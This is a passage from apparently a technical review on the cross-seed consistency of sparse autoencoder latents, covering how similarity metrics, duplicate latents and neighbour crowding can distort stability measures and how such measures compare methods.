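The choice of similarity score can also change whether two latents count as the same feature. Suppose one SAE has a latent that fires for a direction only in computer code, and another SAE has a latent that fires for the same direction only in ordinary prose. Their decoder directions match perfectly, but the latents never fire together. Conversely, two latents that always fire together can have perpendicular decoder directions. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that both cases are possible even when the SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly. Nelson and colleagues prove that even a shared dictionary does not guarantee matching codes.

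Redundant latents can also raise the score. When Choi and colleagues removed the term in their method that discourages near-duplicates, dictionaries for an image model agreed better across seeds (0.85, compared with 0.78 for the full method), but 5,564 of the 12,288 directions were duplicates. Crowding may have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Lim and Dasari found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that latents with many close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to count as stable. These latents may represent common structure in the data, or they may simply have more candidates for a match.

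These problems are most serious when researchers use consistency to rank different methods, such as VPD and layerwise transcoders. The transcoders' directions agree much better across seeds than VPD's do. The problems matter less when the method and dictionary size stay fixed and only the network changes. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights, and found many stable latents for the trained network but very few for the random one. Automated interpretability can miss this difference.
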